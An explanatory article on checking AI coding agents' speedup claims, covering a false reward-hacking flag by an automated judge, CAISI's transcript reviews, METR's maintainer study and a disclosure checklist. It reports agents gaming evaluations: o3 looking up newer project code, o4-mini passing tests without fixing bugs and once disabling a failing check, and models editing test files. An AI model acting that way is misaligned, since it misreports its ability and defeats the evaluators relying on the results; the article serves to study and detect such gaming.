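*When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, an undated blog post, is a developer's account of a false alarm. The developer was working with Claude on a METR challenge to write a fast GPU kernel that computes a running total under a special rule. The challenge also used Claude to review each entry for reward hacking.

The developer added a standard setting that can hide delays in reading memory. According to *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, the entry passed the correctness tests, and the written review called it legitimate and found "no evidence of reward hacking techniques". But the system then flagged the entry for reward hacking and barred it from the leaderboard.

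Nobody else appears to have confirmed the account, but the quoted output contradicts itself. The error may come from the step that turns the written review into a verdict. For example, a program that searched for the words "reward hacking" would find them even in a sentence that denies it. The entry was also about 2% slower than the developer's earlier version, so there was no speedup over that version for reward hacking to explain. Systems that reject entries automatically should show the submitter the judge's reasons and let a person overturn the verdict.

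### Reading the agent's transcript

A patch doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. An agent that copied an expert's solution may submit excellent code, and only the transcript (the record of the agent's messages and commands) will show where the code came from.

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, used language models to search the transcripts of its own agent evaluations. CAISI found that o3 had looked up a newer version of the project's code in two of 498 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks with code that suited the tests but didn't properly fix the bug. In one of these, it disabled the failing check.

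People confirmed each successful case, but the search may have missed others, so the counts are minimums. Failed attempts were much more common. For instance, several models edited the test files, which had no effect because the benchmark restores those files before grading.

CAISI defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. This is the useful definition for speedup claims, because a copied solution misrepresents the agent's ability either way.

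CAISI also explains how it made its judges more reliable:

- It started with judges that flagged too much, had people read the flags, and then narrowed the rubric.
- It told the judges whether the attempt had succeeded and what the intended solution was.
- It gave examples of behaviour to flag and of behaviour to ignore.
- It used several models and treated disagreement between them as a sign that a rule was unclear.

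Clearer rules in the agent's own instructions reduced false alarms as well.

When several judges review a solution, flagging it if any judge objects is better if a person makes the final decision, but a majority rule is better if the system applies a penalty automatically. In their study of coding agents, Gabor and colleagues sent a solution to a human reviewer if any of five judges flagged it. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions and the errors are independent, that rule sends 23% of honest solutions to the reviewer. A majority rule would flag only about 0.1% of them but would miss more hacks.

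### What maintainers reject

A project's maintainers judge more than whether a patch passes its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how much this matters. Four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted.

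The maintainers accepted 68% of those human patches. METR therefore divides the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the project or didn't fix the bug.

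The 68% acceptance rate also shows that one reviewer's rejection is weak evidence against a patch. If two maintainers each had an independent 32% chance of rejecting a good patch, both would reject it only about 10% of the time. The disagreements were often about details, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

These patches fixed bugs, so the rate for optimisations may be higher or lower. The human fixes in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, while Deng and colleagues report a median of 140 lines for the expert patches in GSO. Of those expert patches, 59% also change code in languages other than Python, so a reviewer has more to check. A maintainer may also refuse a correct optimisation because a small gain doesn't justify making the code harder to maintain.

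The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors normally can. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR claims only that test scores overstate how much of the agents' work is ready to use, not that agents are incapable of passing review.

### What a published claim should disclose

Most readers of a speedup claim will never see the patch or the transcript, so they depend on what the developer publishes. Each item in this list lets them check something that the speedup alone can't tell them:

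| Disclosure | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Old code, new code and harness | The result itself, by running it again |
| Baseline version, settings and number format | Whether anyone would run the old program that way |
| Input sizes and values, and the optimised part's share of the running time | Whether the gain applies to the reader's own work |
| Hardware, timing method, margin of error and any fresh timing of the winner | Whether noise or luck explains the gain |
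| Correctness tests, tolerance and what the agent could see | Whether the code could have skipped work or hardcoded answers |
| Number of attempts and failures, and the type of average | Whether a few results dominate |
| Number of flagged attempts, who reviewed them and how they affected the score | How much gaming may remain |
| Memory use and supported inputs | What the speedup costs and where it stops |

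Developers can't always publish everything, especially if the code is private or they want to keep a test secret so they can reuse it. CAISI suggests they share transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, or at least describe their settings and how they looked for cheating.

Anthropic's headline figure of June 2026 is a useful case for this list. The company reported a speedup of about 52× on a task that asks its models to make AI training code run faster. The headline gives only the kind of task and the ratio. From the ratio, a reader can work out that the new code takes about 1.9% of the old time and, by Amdahl's law, that the parts the model improved must have taken at least 98% of the original running time.

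A gain that large is possible if the starting program was simple and left plenty of room for improvement, so a reader needs to know how well optimised it was.

If 52× is an arithmetic mean, one extreme run could also have inflated it. Readers can't tell from the ratio how anyone checked that the new code trains an equally good model, or whether reviewers excluded any runs. They should look for these details in the supporting documents. Headlines normally leave them out, so their absence isn't evidence of a mistake.

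A weak baseline matters less when the speedup figure is used only to compare models, as long as they all start from the same program on the same hardware.
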